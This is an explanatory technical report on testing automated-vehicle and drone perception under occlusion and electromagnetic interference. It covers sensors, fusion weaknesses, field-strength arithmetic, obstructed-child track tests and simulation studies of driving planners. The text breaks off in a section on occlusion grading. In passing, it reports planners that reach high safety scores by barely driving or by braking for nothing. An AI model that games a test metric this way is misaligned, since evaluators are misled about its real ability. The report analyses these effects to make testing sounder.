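# Testing the perception systems of automated vehicles and drones under occlusion and electromagnetic interference

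## How vehicles and drones sense their surroundings, and how occlusion and interference disrupt this

The perception system of an automated vehicle or drone is the sensors and software that turn measurements into a list of nearby objects, a map of free space and an estimate of the machine's own position. In a car, it may serve a driver assistance function that supports a human driver, such as automatic emergency braking, or an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while active. In a drone, the route planner and flight controller depend on it. Perception errors carry through to steering, braking or flight because the later software has no other information about the outside world.

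Engineers try to provoke perception errors before deployment. They send a dummy pedestrian out from behind a parked car, smear mud on a lens or expose a whole vehicle to a strong radio field, and record how the machine responds. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of the sensors, because a disturbance that blinds one kind may not affect another.

### What each sensor measures

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) divides sensors into passive ones, which measure energy already present in the environment, and active ones, which emit energy and measure what comes back. A camera is passive. Its lens focuses ambient light onto a grid of light-sensitive pixels, and a small processor converts the pixel values into a colour image. Software can use colour, texture and shape to tell a cyclist from a post or read a traffic sign. An ordinary image contains no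 distances, so software has to infer depth from geometry, for instance by comparing two viewpoints. Darkness, glare and fog degrade the image.

A lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor sends out laser light and, in the common design, times its return. The distance to an object is d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has therefore reflected off something 30 m away. Repeating this in many directions produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points tracing the surfaces around the vehicle. Lidar works in the dark, but fog, rain and snow scatter its light. A film of water on asphalt can also absorb so much of the light that the road surface is missing from the point cloud, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-looking sensors.

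Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz in cars, to measure the distance, direction and relative speed of objects that reflect them. It works well in darkness and bad weather and has a long range, but its spatial resolution is coarser than that of a camera or lidar. Metal reflects radar strongly, while wood is almost transparent to it (*AD²*, 2026), so a wooden fence that hides a person from the camera may let some of the radar signal through.

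The remaining sensors track the vehicle or drone itself. A satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, which uses systems such as GPS, Galileo and BeiDou, compares the arrival times of synchronised signals from at least four satellites. It needs four signals to solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error.

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Software subtracts gravity from the measured acceleration, adds up the remainder over time to get speed, and adds up speed over time to get position. Small errors grow quickly, an effect called drift. If the estimated orientation is off by a constant tenth of a degree, about 0.017 m/s² of gravity remains in the result, and this error alone shifts the estimated position by about 31 m after one minute. An IMU can therefore bridge short gaps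 in other data, but it needs regular correction from an outside source.

A compass measures the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, but it also responds to nearby steel and to the magnetic fields around electric currents. Gammelli and colleagues mention that building materials containing iron can make even a good electronic compass useless in some indoor spaces.

### From measurements to objects and position

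Manufacturers combine these sensors in very different proportions. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for the sixth-generation system of robotaxi company Waymo, and 12 cameras, 8 lidars, 6 radars and 12 short-range ultrasonic sensors for the RT6 of its Chinese competitor Baidu Apollo. Tesla uses 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar. A test result for one of these vehicles is therefore a poor predictor of how the others would perform.

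Sensor fusion is the combination of data from several sensors into one estimate. Software first aligns the measurements in time and space, and then weighs them. Gammelli and colleagues express the weighing as a probability rule:

p(x | Z) ∝ p(x) · p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x) · …

Here x is the unknown state, such as the distance to the car ahead, Z is the set of measurements z₁, z₂ and so on, and p(x) is the probability distribution of x before the measurements arrive. The rule multiplies the likelihoods of the measurements, so a precise sensor moves the estimate more than an imprecise one.

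An example with invented numbers shows a strength and a weakness of this method. Suppose a radar measures 40 m to the car ahead with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 m, and a camera estimates 44 m with a typical error of 5 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution and there is no strong prior belief, each reading is weighted by one over its squared error, and the fused distance is 40.0 m. Now suppose a disturbance changes the radar reading to 55 m, but the software still assumes an error of 0.5 m. The fused distance rises to 54.9 m, and its calculated uncertainty is unchanged. The two readings now differ by 11 m, which is only slightly more than two standard deviations of their combined error, so a consistency check that rejects differences beyond three standard deviations would accept the faulty radar reading.

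Learned fusion has a similar weakness. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) reports that common designs weight data by its content, without accounting for the physical reliability of the sensor that produced it. Cameras and lidars complement each other only while both are working properly. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured five fusion designs and likewise found that having a second sensor did not in itself make them robust.

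The stage at which sensor data are combined also affects how faults spread. Early fusion combines raw data, mid-level fusion combines features extracted from each sensor's data, and late fusion combines finished detections. Gupta and Passerone explain that in the first two designs, corrupted data can spread through the shared representation before any independent check takes place. Late fusion gives engineers separate detections to compare, but loses some of the evidence available from combining the data earlier. Possenti and colleagues observe that a fusion system can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so the operator may not learn of the fault. Fusion also depends on at least one sensor working properly, and a single cause can disturb several at once.

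### Hidden objects, covered sensors and electromagnetic interference

Scene occlusion occurs when something hides all or part of an object from the sensor. The standard example is a child behind a parked van. Even a perfect camera in the same place could not see the hidden part. The remedies are a different viewpoint, a lower speed, or software that allows for people it cannot yet detect.

Sensor blockage occurs when dirt, water, snow or damage on or near the sensor covers part of its view. A van that blocks the view is out of the way after a few metres of driving, whereas mud on a camera stays in the same part of every image until someone cleans it off, which gives software a chance to notice it. Dirt or water on a radar's cover weakens the signal without leaving an obvious dark patch.

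Electromagnetic interference (EMI) is unwanted electromagnetic energy, intentional or not, that disturbs a circuit or masks a signal. It can affect a clean sensor with a clear view, and a bystander may notice nothing unusual. The effect can vanish when the source switches off, which makes it hard to reconstruct after an accident.

The field's terminology does not clearly separate occlusion from interference. Possenti and colleagues write of "occlusions from raindrops" on a camera, which is blockage. They also list "foliage interference", meaning that roadside plants absorb and scatter radar signals, which is much closer to occlusion than to electromagnetic interference. They classify both mud on a sensor and crosstalk from another vehicle's radar as environmental faults. This grouping makes sense for safety analysis because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems,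 while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. The grouping is too coarse for testing, however, because mud tests need a spray rig and crosstalk tests need a second radar.

EMI reaches a perception system by two routes. In the first, energy enters through cables and circuits that were not designed to receive it. A wire acts as an antenna, and a radio field drives a small current through it that adds to the signal on the wire or disturbs a chip's supply voltage. Even a camera, which does not use radio waves, can lose frames this way. Shielding, filters and careful wiring help because the unwanted energy usually differs in frequency from the signal in the wire.

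Interference can also arrive in the band that the sensor is built to receive, for example from another radar at 77 GHz, another lidar's laser pulses, or a transmitter on a satellite navigation frequency. A simple filter cannot remove it without also removing the wanted signal. The National Physical Laboratory warned in *Performance Testing for Sensors in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that the many active sensors in dense traffic would raise the noise floor, even with methods such as frequency hopping. The noise floor is the background level below which a receiver cannot pick out an echo, so faint targets are the first to be lost as it rises.

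### How strong is a radio field?

Engineers state the severity of a radio disturbance as field strength, the strength of the electric part of the field, in volts per metre (V/m). It follows from the power of the transmitter and the distance. Let P be the power fed to the antenna, in watts, and G the antenna's gain, the factor by which it concentrates power in its main direction compared with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At distance d, in metres, the power has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the power density in the main direction is P·G/(4πd²). In free space the power density also equals E²/(120π), where 120π ohms, about 377, is a constant called the impedance of free space. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for E gives

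E = √(30·P·G)/d

With P·G = 100 W and d = 3 m, E = √3000/3, or about 18 V/m. At 6 m it falls to 9 V/m. Doubling the field at a fixed distance takes four times the power, and 100 V/m at 3 m would take 3,000 W. The formula assumes open space and a point well away from the antenna. Reflections from the ground or metal can raise or lower the actual field. Immunity tests, which check whether equipment keeps working under a set disturbance, therefore usually take place in an anechoic chamber, a shielded room with absorbing walls.

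Field strength is a good measure for interference that enters through cables but a poor one for in-band interference, whose effect depends on its strength relative to the wanted signal. A 1 W transmitter without antenna gain produces only about 5 mV/m at 1 km, which is over three thousand times weaker than the field in the example above and harmless to ordinary wiring. But a GPS signal reaches the ground at roughly 4 µV/m, so on the same frequency the transmitter's signal would be more than a million times as powerful.

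### What testers count as a failure

ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, and Possenti and colleagues adopt this distinction. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a loose connector. An error is the resulting difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one. A failure is the loss of the intended behaviour. Perception tests mostly count the outcomes below, which are all commonly called failures, although some are errors under the ISO definitions.

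| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The system does not list an object that is there | A pedestrian in plain view is absent from the object list |
| False object | The system lists an object that is not there | A radar echo bounces off a barrier and appears as a second car |
| Late detection | The system lists the object, but too late for a normal response | A cyclist appears in the list just before impact |
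| Wrong position | The system puts an object, or the machine itself, in the wrong place | A drone's estimated position drifts away from its true one |
| Silent failure | The output is wrong and the system does not flag it | The fused distance of 54.9 m in the example above |
| Self-switch-off | The system or one of its functions stops working | Emergency braking shuts down and a warning lamp lights |

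The categories overlap because any of the first four can also be silent, so a careful test report records both what went wrong and whether the system raised a warning. Misses also trade off against false objects. If developers lower the confidence threshold for accepting a detection, the software misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for more shadows, so a low miss rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate.

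Late detection is the easiest failure to overlook, because a test that only checks whether the system found the object counts it as a success. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a case in which the system's confidence climbed slowly from near zero to about 0.68 at a distance of 16.55 m and then dropped again. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 1.2 seconds. It needs about 12 m to stop under hard braking at 8 m/s², which leaves roughly a third of a second for the software to decide and the brakes to build up pressure. Processing adds further delay. In a drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, object detection runs about 30 times a second, but the three-dimensional map updates only about twice a second.

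When a system switches itself off in response to a disturbance, how serious that is depends on who can take over. In a car with an attentive driver, switching off may be the best available response. In a driverless car, the automated driving system (ADS) must still bring the vehicle to a safe stop. A drone that loses its position estimate in flight cannot simply stop where it is.

### The levels of testing

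A component test examines a single part, such as a receiver chip or a camera board, on a laboratory bench. It is cheap and repeatable, and it can show how the part fails and at what level of disturbance, but not whether the fault would reach the object list.

A sensor test measures the range, accuracy and noise of the complete unit, often in a compact chamber with targets at known distances. The National Physical Laboratory wanted testers to have access to the raw data inside the sensor, because without it they cannot tell hardware weaknesses from those in the built-in software. In 2020 the laboratory found no standard metrics for sensor performance in automated driving. Testing a sensor on its own also leaves out the vehicle's wiring, its bodywork and the other sensors it will operate with.

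A car or drone tested whole in a large anechoic chamber has its real cables and shielding, so problems appear that no bench test of the parts would produce. The main weakness of these tests is the lack of realistic surroundings. A car on rollers in a shielded room has no traffic around it, so testers must stage whatever its sensors are supposed to detect.

Simulation can run any number of scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage, but its computed disturbances reproduce only what its makers put into the model. If a sensor manufacturer will not share data, as the National Physical Laboratory reported, outsiders cannot model the sensor accurately. Fault injection, the deliberate addition of a defined error to hardware, data or software, can apply simulated faults to real recordings. Possenti and colleagues have published 94 fault injection routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and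 26 for radars, each with four degrees of severity. These routines imitate only the effects of a disturbance, so they can show how a detector copes with missing lidar points, but not how often mud or a radio field would remove those points. A recording also cannot react to the software being tested, so the recorded car keeps driving even if the software brakes.

Track tests and test flights combine real sensors, real physics and the machine's own reactions. Each run takes time and money, so testers can do only a small number, and weather and light change between runs. It can also be hard to tell what caused an outcome. In American Automobile Association track tests cited in the laboratory's study, cars with automatic emergency braking, travelling at 20 mph in daylight, hit an adult dummy crossing the road 60 percent of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the sensors missed the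 dummy, the software recognised it too late, or the brakes were applied too weakly.

Regulators therefore ask for a mix of test methods. The UN rules of June 2026 on automated driving require simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026), and set credibility criteria for virtual test tools. Two concepts link these tests to approval. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the manufacturer intends a system to operate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim in the safety case needs a test at a suitable level. For example, a claim that emergency braking keeps working in a strong radio field needs a test of the whole vehicle in a chamber, while a claim about pedestrians on wet roads at night needs track runs and a simulation checked against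 them.

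## Tests with road users hidden behind obstacles

When a child steps out from behind a parked van, the outcome depends mostly on how much time the approaching car has to react. The reaction window, W, is the time between the child becoming visible and the collision that would occur if nobody reacted. It depends on where the van is parked and how fast the child and the car are moving.

### How fast can a car approach?

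A car travelling at speed v is a distance v·W from the point of collision when the child appears. It keeps its speed during the system delay t, while the software detects the child and the brakes build up pressure, and covers v·t. At constant braking a, it then needs a further v²/(2a) to stop. The car stops in time only if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·W

Dividing by v and solving for the speed gives

v ≤ 2a(W − t)

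With hard braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, a window of 1.5 s allows a speed of 16 m/s, or about 58 km/h. A window of 0.8 s allows 4.8 m/s, or about 17 km/h. The permissible speed falls by 70 percent even though the window shrinks by less than half, because the delay is the same in both cases. Each tenth of a second that engineers cut from the delay raises the permissible speed by almost 6 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², a 1.5 s window allows 36 km/h.

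A car that is going too fast to stop in time still slows down before the impact. Its impact speed is √(v² − 2a·v·(W − t)), so if a child appears 11 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h, giving it a window of 0.8 s, the car hits the child at about 40 km/h. Slowing down early lengthens the window and shortens the stopping distance. Had the car already slowed to 30 km/h, the same 11 m would have given it a window of 1.3 s, and it would have stopped after 8.5 m.

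The formula treats a full stop as the only way out. A car can also swerve, or pass before the child reaches its path.

### Track tests with a child dummy

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards safety stars to new cars, runs a test called Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Child Obstructed. Under the protocol for ratings from 2023, testers park two cars in a row beside the lane and hide a soft dummy the size of a seven-year-old behind them. The test car approaches at a steady speed, and the testers repeat the run at higher speeds, up to 60 km/h. A drive system pulls the dummy into the car's path at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the car's front would hit it if the car did not brake. Instruments record when the car brakes and its speed at any impact. A car that hits the dummy at a much reduced speed can still earn points.

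The US test has a similar layout but stricter scoring. It is part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted in May 2024 for cars and light trucks. In daylight, a dummy of the same size comes out at 5 km/h from behind two vehicles parked on the right. Testers may choose any approach speed from 10 to 50 km/h. The car passes only if it brakes automatically and does not touch the dummy.

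A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. If the parked cars stand 1 m to the side of the test car's path and the test car is 1.8 m wide, the dummy has to cover 1.9 m between leaving cover and reaching the middle of the car's front. This takes about 1.4 s at 5 km/h. With the braking and delay used above, the car can stop in time from at most 50 km/h, the top of the US range. At 60 km/h it would hit the dummy at roughly 25 km/h, so meeting a no-contact rule at that speed would require a shorter delay or harder braking.

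The result depends heavily on the child's pace. Both programmes describe the child as running, but the dummy moves at 5 km/h, which is a brisk walk for an adult. If it moved at 10 km/h, the window would halve to about 0.7 s and the permissible speed would drop to 11 km/h. A pass in either test is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle would avoid a child who sprints after a ball.

In both tests, the car holds its speed until the safety system intervenes. This suits tests of emergency braking, where a human driver chooses the speed. But a car cannot earn credit for slowing down near a row of parked vehicles, which is a large part of what an ADS should do.

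Manufacturers do not yet have to meet the US standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the obstructed-pedestrian scenario six months after the rule appeared. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal has a 60-day public comment period, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the change as settled.

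NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement includes no failure rates, and neither weakness is specific to hidden pedestrians. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which considers the delay unnecessary. It finds the delay especially odd because the same department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. NHTSA (2025) also postponed the new pedestrian braking test in the US consumer ratings by one model year, so the ratings will not make up for the delay soon.

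The best-known public failure rate comes from the American Automobile Association's 2019 tests. Four cars of that model year, travelling at 20 mph, hit a child dummy in 89 percent of runs when it darted out from between two parked cars. Sensors and software have changed too much since then for that figure to describe current cars.

### Simulated encounters with a set reaction window

Recordings of real traffic contain almost no cases suitable for simulated tests with hidden road users. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) replayed 33,648 short traffic logs from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with a standard simulated car on the recorded route. In 19 percent of the logs, the car met hidden road users who could have reached its path, but only three logs contained a conflict that met the test requirements.

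Researchers therefore insert hidden road users into the recordings. Most existing generators search for a movement that makes the tested car crash. They do not control when the road user comes into view, so a crash may mean either that the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, reacted badly or that it could not have avoided the crash.

OnCue, the generator that Ma and colleagues built, sets the moment an inserted road user comes into view separately from the moment of contact. It times both against a simulated car that follows the recorded route and responds to recorded traffic but ignores the inserted road user. The tester picks a contact point on that car's path and a reaction window. If the car reaches the contact point 5.0 s into the recording and the tester wants a window of 1.5 s, the road user must come into view at 3.5 s.

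OnCue then works backwards to find the first point on the road user's route that is visible from the reference car at 3.5 s, and constructs a hidden starting position from which a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle could plausibly reach both points on time. A neural network trained on recorded traffic generates 64 movements through the two points. OnCue discards movements that break physical limits, come into view too early or miss the requested window by more than 0.2 s. It counts a road user as exposed when at least one of five lines from the sensor to the road user's centre and corners is clear within 80 m, for three frames in a row.

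Testers need to control the times of both exposure and contact, not just the window between them. If both came half a second late, the window would still be 1.5 s, but the recorded traffic would have moved on, and a gap the car could have swerved into might have closed. Controlling both times lets testers change the length of the window while keeping the place of the conflict and the surrounding traffic the same.

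Depending on the type of road user, 90.1 to 96.6 percent of the encounters that passed the checks had both events within 0.2 s of the requested times. Finding a starting position that hides the road user is harder, and OnCue could construct one for only 22.6 percent of pedestrian requests, 16.5 percent of cyclist requests and 13.4 percent of vehicle requests.

Ma and colleagues also adapted five other generators (CAT, KING, GOOSE, SEAL and SAGE) to the same vehicle encounters. OnCue matched the requested time window in 92.8 percent of cases, while KING, the best of the others, matched it in 42.1 percent. This comparison favours OnCue because it covers only requests that OnCue had already solved, and the other generators do not accept a requested time. Over all vehicle requests with a starting position, OnCue matched the window in 40.2 percent of cases and KING in 27.3 percent.

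### Which collisions could the car still have avoided?

A collision rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether any driver could have avoided the collisions. To find out, OnCue runs a brute-force search through a library of 1,316 manoeuvres for each encounter. The manoeuvres combine speed changes, such as braking at up to 8.3 m/s² or braking and then recovering, with steering, such as holding an offset, swerving and returning, or changing lane. A simulated car carries out each manoeuvre, and the program checks for contact with the road user, at-fault contact with other traffic and violations of road or vehicle limits.

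The search starts from the moment of exposure. If at least one manoeuvre is safe, the case is labelled Reactive, because the car could still avoid the collision after the road user appeared. If none is safe, the search restarts from the earlier moment at which the car would have seen the road user had the obstacles been transparent. The car still cannot drive through the obstacles. A case that is avoidable only from this earlier moment is labelled Anticipatory. In such a case, a car that arrives at the reference car's speed can no longer avoid the collision when the road user appears.

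The labels overestimate the car's ability to avoid a collision in some respects. The search uses the other road users' future movements, and its manoeuvres begin at the moment of exposure. When Ma and colleagues added a delay of 0.5 s, 78.1 percent of the 484 Reactive cases in their test set still had a safe manoeuvre, but the share was only 65.5 percent for inserted vehicles. Gaps in the manoeuvre library have the opposite effect, making some avoidable cases look Anticipatory. About 8 percent of the cases that looked Anticipatory with a basic set of 288 manoeuvres turned out to be avoidable after exposure with the full library. A still larger library would probably show that a few more are avoidable.

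The Anticipatory label depends heavily on the approach speed. When the team cut the reference car's desired speed by 20 percent, 46 percent of the pedestrian cases and 53 percent of the cyclist cases with this label lost it, nearly all because they became avoidable after exposure. This agrees with the calculation at the start of the section, where slowing down early had two benefits.

### Results for five planners

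Ma and colleagues tested five planners. Three are variants of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that sets a car's speed from the traffic ahead. The basic variant responds only to what is visible, the conservative one has a target speed of 30 percent of normal, and the occlusion-aware one allows for possible hidden road users near parked vehicles and crossing lanes and prepares to brake for them. The other two planners are PDM-Closed, which simulates several possible paths and picks the best, and LatentDriver, a neural network trained on recorded driving.

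The table gives the results for pedestrians, from 61 Anticipatory and 216 Reactive cases. The percentages are collision rates, weighted by how common each type of case was among all generated encounters. For the Anticipatory cases, the last column gives the median distance covered in 4 s when nobody steps out.

| Planner | Anticipatory cases, normal view | Anticipatory cases, transparent obstacles | Reactive cases, normal view | Distance in 4 s |
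|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, basic | 100.0% | 7.2% | 6.5% | 40.9 m |
| IDM, conservative | 11.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 23.9 m |
| IDM, occlusion-aware | 23.7% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 26.0% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 45.6 m |

The 100 percent collision rate in the first row is almost guaranteed, because the Anticipatory label means that the search found no way to avoid a collision from the reference car's position and speed, and the basic variant drives much like the reference car. The comparison with transparent obstacles is more informative. When the basic variant can see the pedestrian early, its collision rate falls to 7.2 percent, so it lacks caution near places it cannot see into.

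Accounting for possible hidden pedestrians helped a great deal, but driving slowly everywhere worked better. The conservative variant, which drove slowly, collided less often than the occlusion-aware one with every type of road user, and it also covered more distance in the pedestrian cases. The occlusion-aware variant covered more distance only when a hidden vehicle emerged (49.3 m against 36.7 m), but it collided more often in those cases (16.0 percent against 11.1 percent).

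A planner can have a low collision rate and still have a low success rate. Ma and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the planner faced the hazard on schedule, avoided it and broke no other rules. By that standard, the conservative variant succeeded in 6.1 percent of the pedestrian cases in the first column. A very slow car often arrives late or never comes close enough to make the pedestrian start moving.

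To isolate the effect of time, the team varied the window between 1, 2 and 3 s at the same places and in the same traffic. Over 110 situations, PDM-Closed's rate of collisions with cyclists fell from 59.1 percent at 1 s to 5.5 percent at 3 s. Unavoidable collisions at short windows account for very little of this fall, since the rate still dropped by 52.3 percentage points in the 107 situations that were Reactive at every window. At 1 s, PDM-Closed therefore hit the cyclist in more than half of the situations where a safe manoeuvre existed.

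LatentDriver's collision rate with cyclists showed the opposite trend, rising from 66.0 percent at 1 s to 82.0 percent at 3 s, although more time should make the task easier. Ma and colleagues attributed part of this rise to LatentDriver getting past before the cyclist arrived in the 1 s runs. They examined 29 situations in which it avoided the cyclist at 1 s but hit the cyclist at 3 s. In the 1 s runs, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist appeared, so it had a good chance of clearing the contact point first. In the 3 s runs, its median peak braking was zero. A test with only the 1 s window would have counted these 29 situations as successful avoidance.

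The team acknowledges that the shorter windows also contain faster cyclists, because a cyclist who appears later but arrives at the same time has to ride faster. The trends therefore reflect both the shorter window and the higher speed.

### Failing to see, to react or to slow down beforehand

A collision with a hidden road user can have at least three causes, each with a different remedy. The planner may never receive the information that someone is there, it may receive the information but respond too weakly, or it may respond as well as possible when the vehicle is already going too fast to avoid the collision.

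LatentDriver's collision rate stayed the same with transparent obstacles, which points to the first cause. The released version of the network receives only road users inside an 80 by 20 m rectangle centred on the car. If the 20 m is the width, the planner receives no data on a cyclist more than 10 m to the side, even one in full view. At 5 m/s, such a cyclist would enter the rectangle only 2 s before reaching the car's path, whatever the nominal window. Faster brakes would not help with this. Such failures can also occur because the system does not detect people who are only partly visible, which requires different tests.

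Collisions attributed to occlusion often also involve a failure to react. The generator OCC-Gen identifies collisions caused by hidden road users by keeping cases in which the planner crashes with normal vision but not when obstacles are transparent. Ma and colleagues applied this rule to 515 of their own cases with the PDM-Closed planner, and it kept 56. In 35 of these, the search had found a safe manoeuvre after the road user came into view, so the planner could have avoided the collision by responding better, even without seeing the road user earlier.

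*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models that plan a path from camera images and driving instructions. In the simulated scenes, a pedestrian comes out from behind an inserted vehicle 1.1 to 2.0 s before the collision point. The tests score slowing before the pedestrian appears separately from braking afterwards. Each scene also has a version with the same vehicle but no pedestrian, which reveals unnecessary braking.

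LAW, a planner without a language model that the team tested for comparison, at first avoided a predicted collision in 96.7 percent of the checks. The twin scenes were essential for interpreting this score, because they showed that LAW achieved it by hardly driving. In those scenes, it braked unnecessarily in every check and made only 11 percent of the normal progress.

Luo and colleagues then trained the models on scenes in which they had failed. For AutoVLA, one of the language-based models, the share of collision-free predictions rose from 26.1 to 57.9 percent. Its score for slowing before the obstacle rose from 0.100 to 0.575, but its score for braking once the pedestrian had appeared rose only from 0.090 to 0.115. ReCogDrive, the other language-based model, improved similarly. Both had learned to approach parked vehicles more carefully but had learned little about how to respond when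 someone stepped out. The rule-based driver they imitated slowed before every obstacle, whether or not a pedestrian then appeared.

Ma and colleagues found a related effect when they trained LatentDriver on safe manoeuvres from their search. Its collision rate on the Reactive cases fell to 23.7 percent, compared with 78.4 percent after the same amount of training on ordinary recordings. To measure how much of this came from lower speed, the team scaled down the movements of the model trained only on recordings until it covered the same distance as the one trained on safe manoeuvres. This change alone produced 57 percent of the improvement. The rest suggests that the model trained on safe manoeuvres had also learned something about responding to hazards.

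A more cautious car makes slower progress, and some methods let the designer set this trade-off explicitly. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, limit the car's controls so that the probability of staying collision-free remains at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the designer will accept. They estimate this probability by simulating many approaches in which the car drives normally until a pedestrian appears and then brakes hard. With ε set to zero, the car might be unable to move until it had seen everything behind the obstacle. They report that in the driving simulator CARLA the method kept the car safe without making it overly cautious. The guarantee depends on accurate assumptions about how often pedestrians appear and how they move. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and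 Symbolic Reasoning*, build caution into the input of a learned braking system by giving trucks more weight than cars, because trucks can hide more of the scene. Their system also performed better than simpler versions in CARLA.

### How realistic are the tests?

Track dummies are soft enough for a car to hit without damage, and their makers shape and coat them to look like a person to cameras and radar. However, a real child may stop, turn back or speed up on noticing the car, whereas the dummy keeps to its programmed path. Defenders of the method answer that a test used to compare cars has to give every car the same task, and that an unpredictable dummy would make it impossible to tell whether a car did well through ability or luck. This is a good reason to use the dummy for comparing cars, but not for treating the failure rate on the track as an estimate of the failure rate on the road.

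The rule that sets a hidden person in motion can change the test result. In some OnCue tests, a standing pedestrian or cyclist starts moving when the tested car comes near, and in others they start at a fixed time. Switching from the first method to the second lowered PDM-Closed's collision rate by 15 percentage points in the Reactive cyclist cases where the team could compare the two. With a fixed start time, a car can avoid hitting the cyclist just by running late, which can't happen when the cyclist waits for the car to come near.

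Replayed road users do not react to an inserted one. In 45.7 percent of the vehicle encounters in the comparison of generators, the inserted vehicle overlapped with a recorded road user at some point. When Ma and colleagues removed the 124 of their 644 planner tests in which this happened, the trends for pedestrians and cyclists held, including the fall for PDM-Closed and the rise for LatentDriver. For inserted vehicles, only 6 of 31 Anticipatory cases were left, too few to support a conclusion.

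Traffic that cannot react also makes cautious driving look riskier than it is. In replays of natural encounters without an inserted hazard, LatentDriver came into contact with the other road user in 23.4 percent of cases after the safety training, compared with 3.4 percent after training on recordings alone. Most of these contacts involved following vehicles, which could not brake when the car ahead slowed down. Real drivers would often have braked, though frequent unexplained slowing might still cause some rear-end collisions.

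OnCue does not simulate sensor data. It gives a planner with normal vision the position of every road user in its line of sight, even if only one corner is visible. Real detection software would often need more of the road user to be visible, so the true reaction window would be shorter. However, this simplification rules out image recognition errors as a cause of collisions. The planners may also differ from their published versions. Ma and colleagues strengthened PDM-Closed's emergency brake, among other changes. Without these changes, its collision rate in Reactive cases would have been 49.8 percent instead of 29.8 percent.

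Luo and colleagues come closer to real sensing. They reconstruct recorded streets in three dimensions, insert scanned people and vehicles, and render new camera images as the car moves. They then test three versions of ReCogDrive, without extra training on real images, in a full-size car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The first version is the original, and the second was trained in open loop, where the model's plan does not affect the next image it receives. The third was trained in open loop and then in closed loop, where the model's driving determines the next image.

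| ReCogDrive version | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages on the track | Median speed when the dummy appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.3% | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s |
| After open-loop training | 42.9% | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s |
| After further closed-loop training | 85.9% | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s |

The improvement from the first version to the second supports the use of simulated training. But the closed-loop version, which did best in simulation, came second on the track. With only five runs each, chance alone would produce a gap this large in favour of the open-loop version about a quarter of the time if the two trained versions were equally good. Tests on camera images recorded at the track suggest that the reversal is real. On these images, 98.9 percent of the open-loop version's predictions were collision-free, compared with 64.5 percent of the closed-loop version's. Luo and colleagues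 suspect that closed-loop training put too much emphasis on the first point of the planned path and too little on the rest.

The track runs also show that the geometry had little to do with the failures. With the original version of the model, the car was travelling at about 14 km/h when the dummy appeared, a median of 1.9 s from the conflict point. Braking at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, a car needs about 3 m to stop from that speed, and more than 7 m was available. The model nevertheless slowed the car by a median of only about 1 m/s, and the safety driver had to brake in four of the five runs.

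## Tests with partly hidden objects and covered sensors

A planner cannot brake for a pedestrian whom the detection software has not yet recognised, and the software usually cannot recognise a person from an elbow alone. To measure how much of a person must be visible, testers run the software on images whose contents they already know and count the people it misses. The same method works when dirt, water or ice covers the sensor.

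### Grading occlusion

KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings from Germany, has labels that grade each pedestrian by eye as fully visible (level 0), partly occluded (1), largely occluded (2) or unknown (3). CityPersons, a set of labelled street images, allows a finer measure, the visible fraction:

v = area of the box around the visible part / area of the box around the whole body

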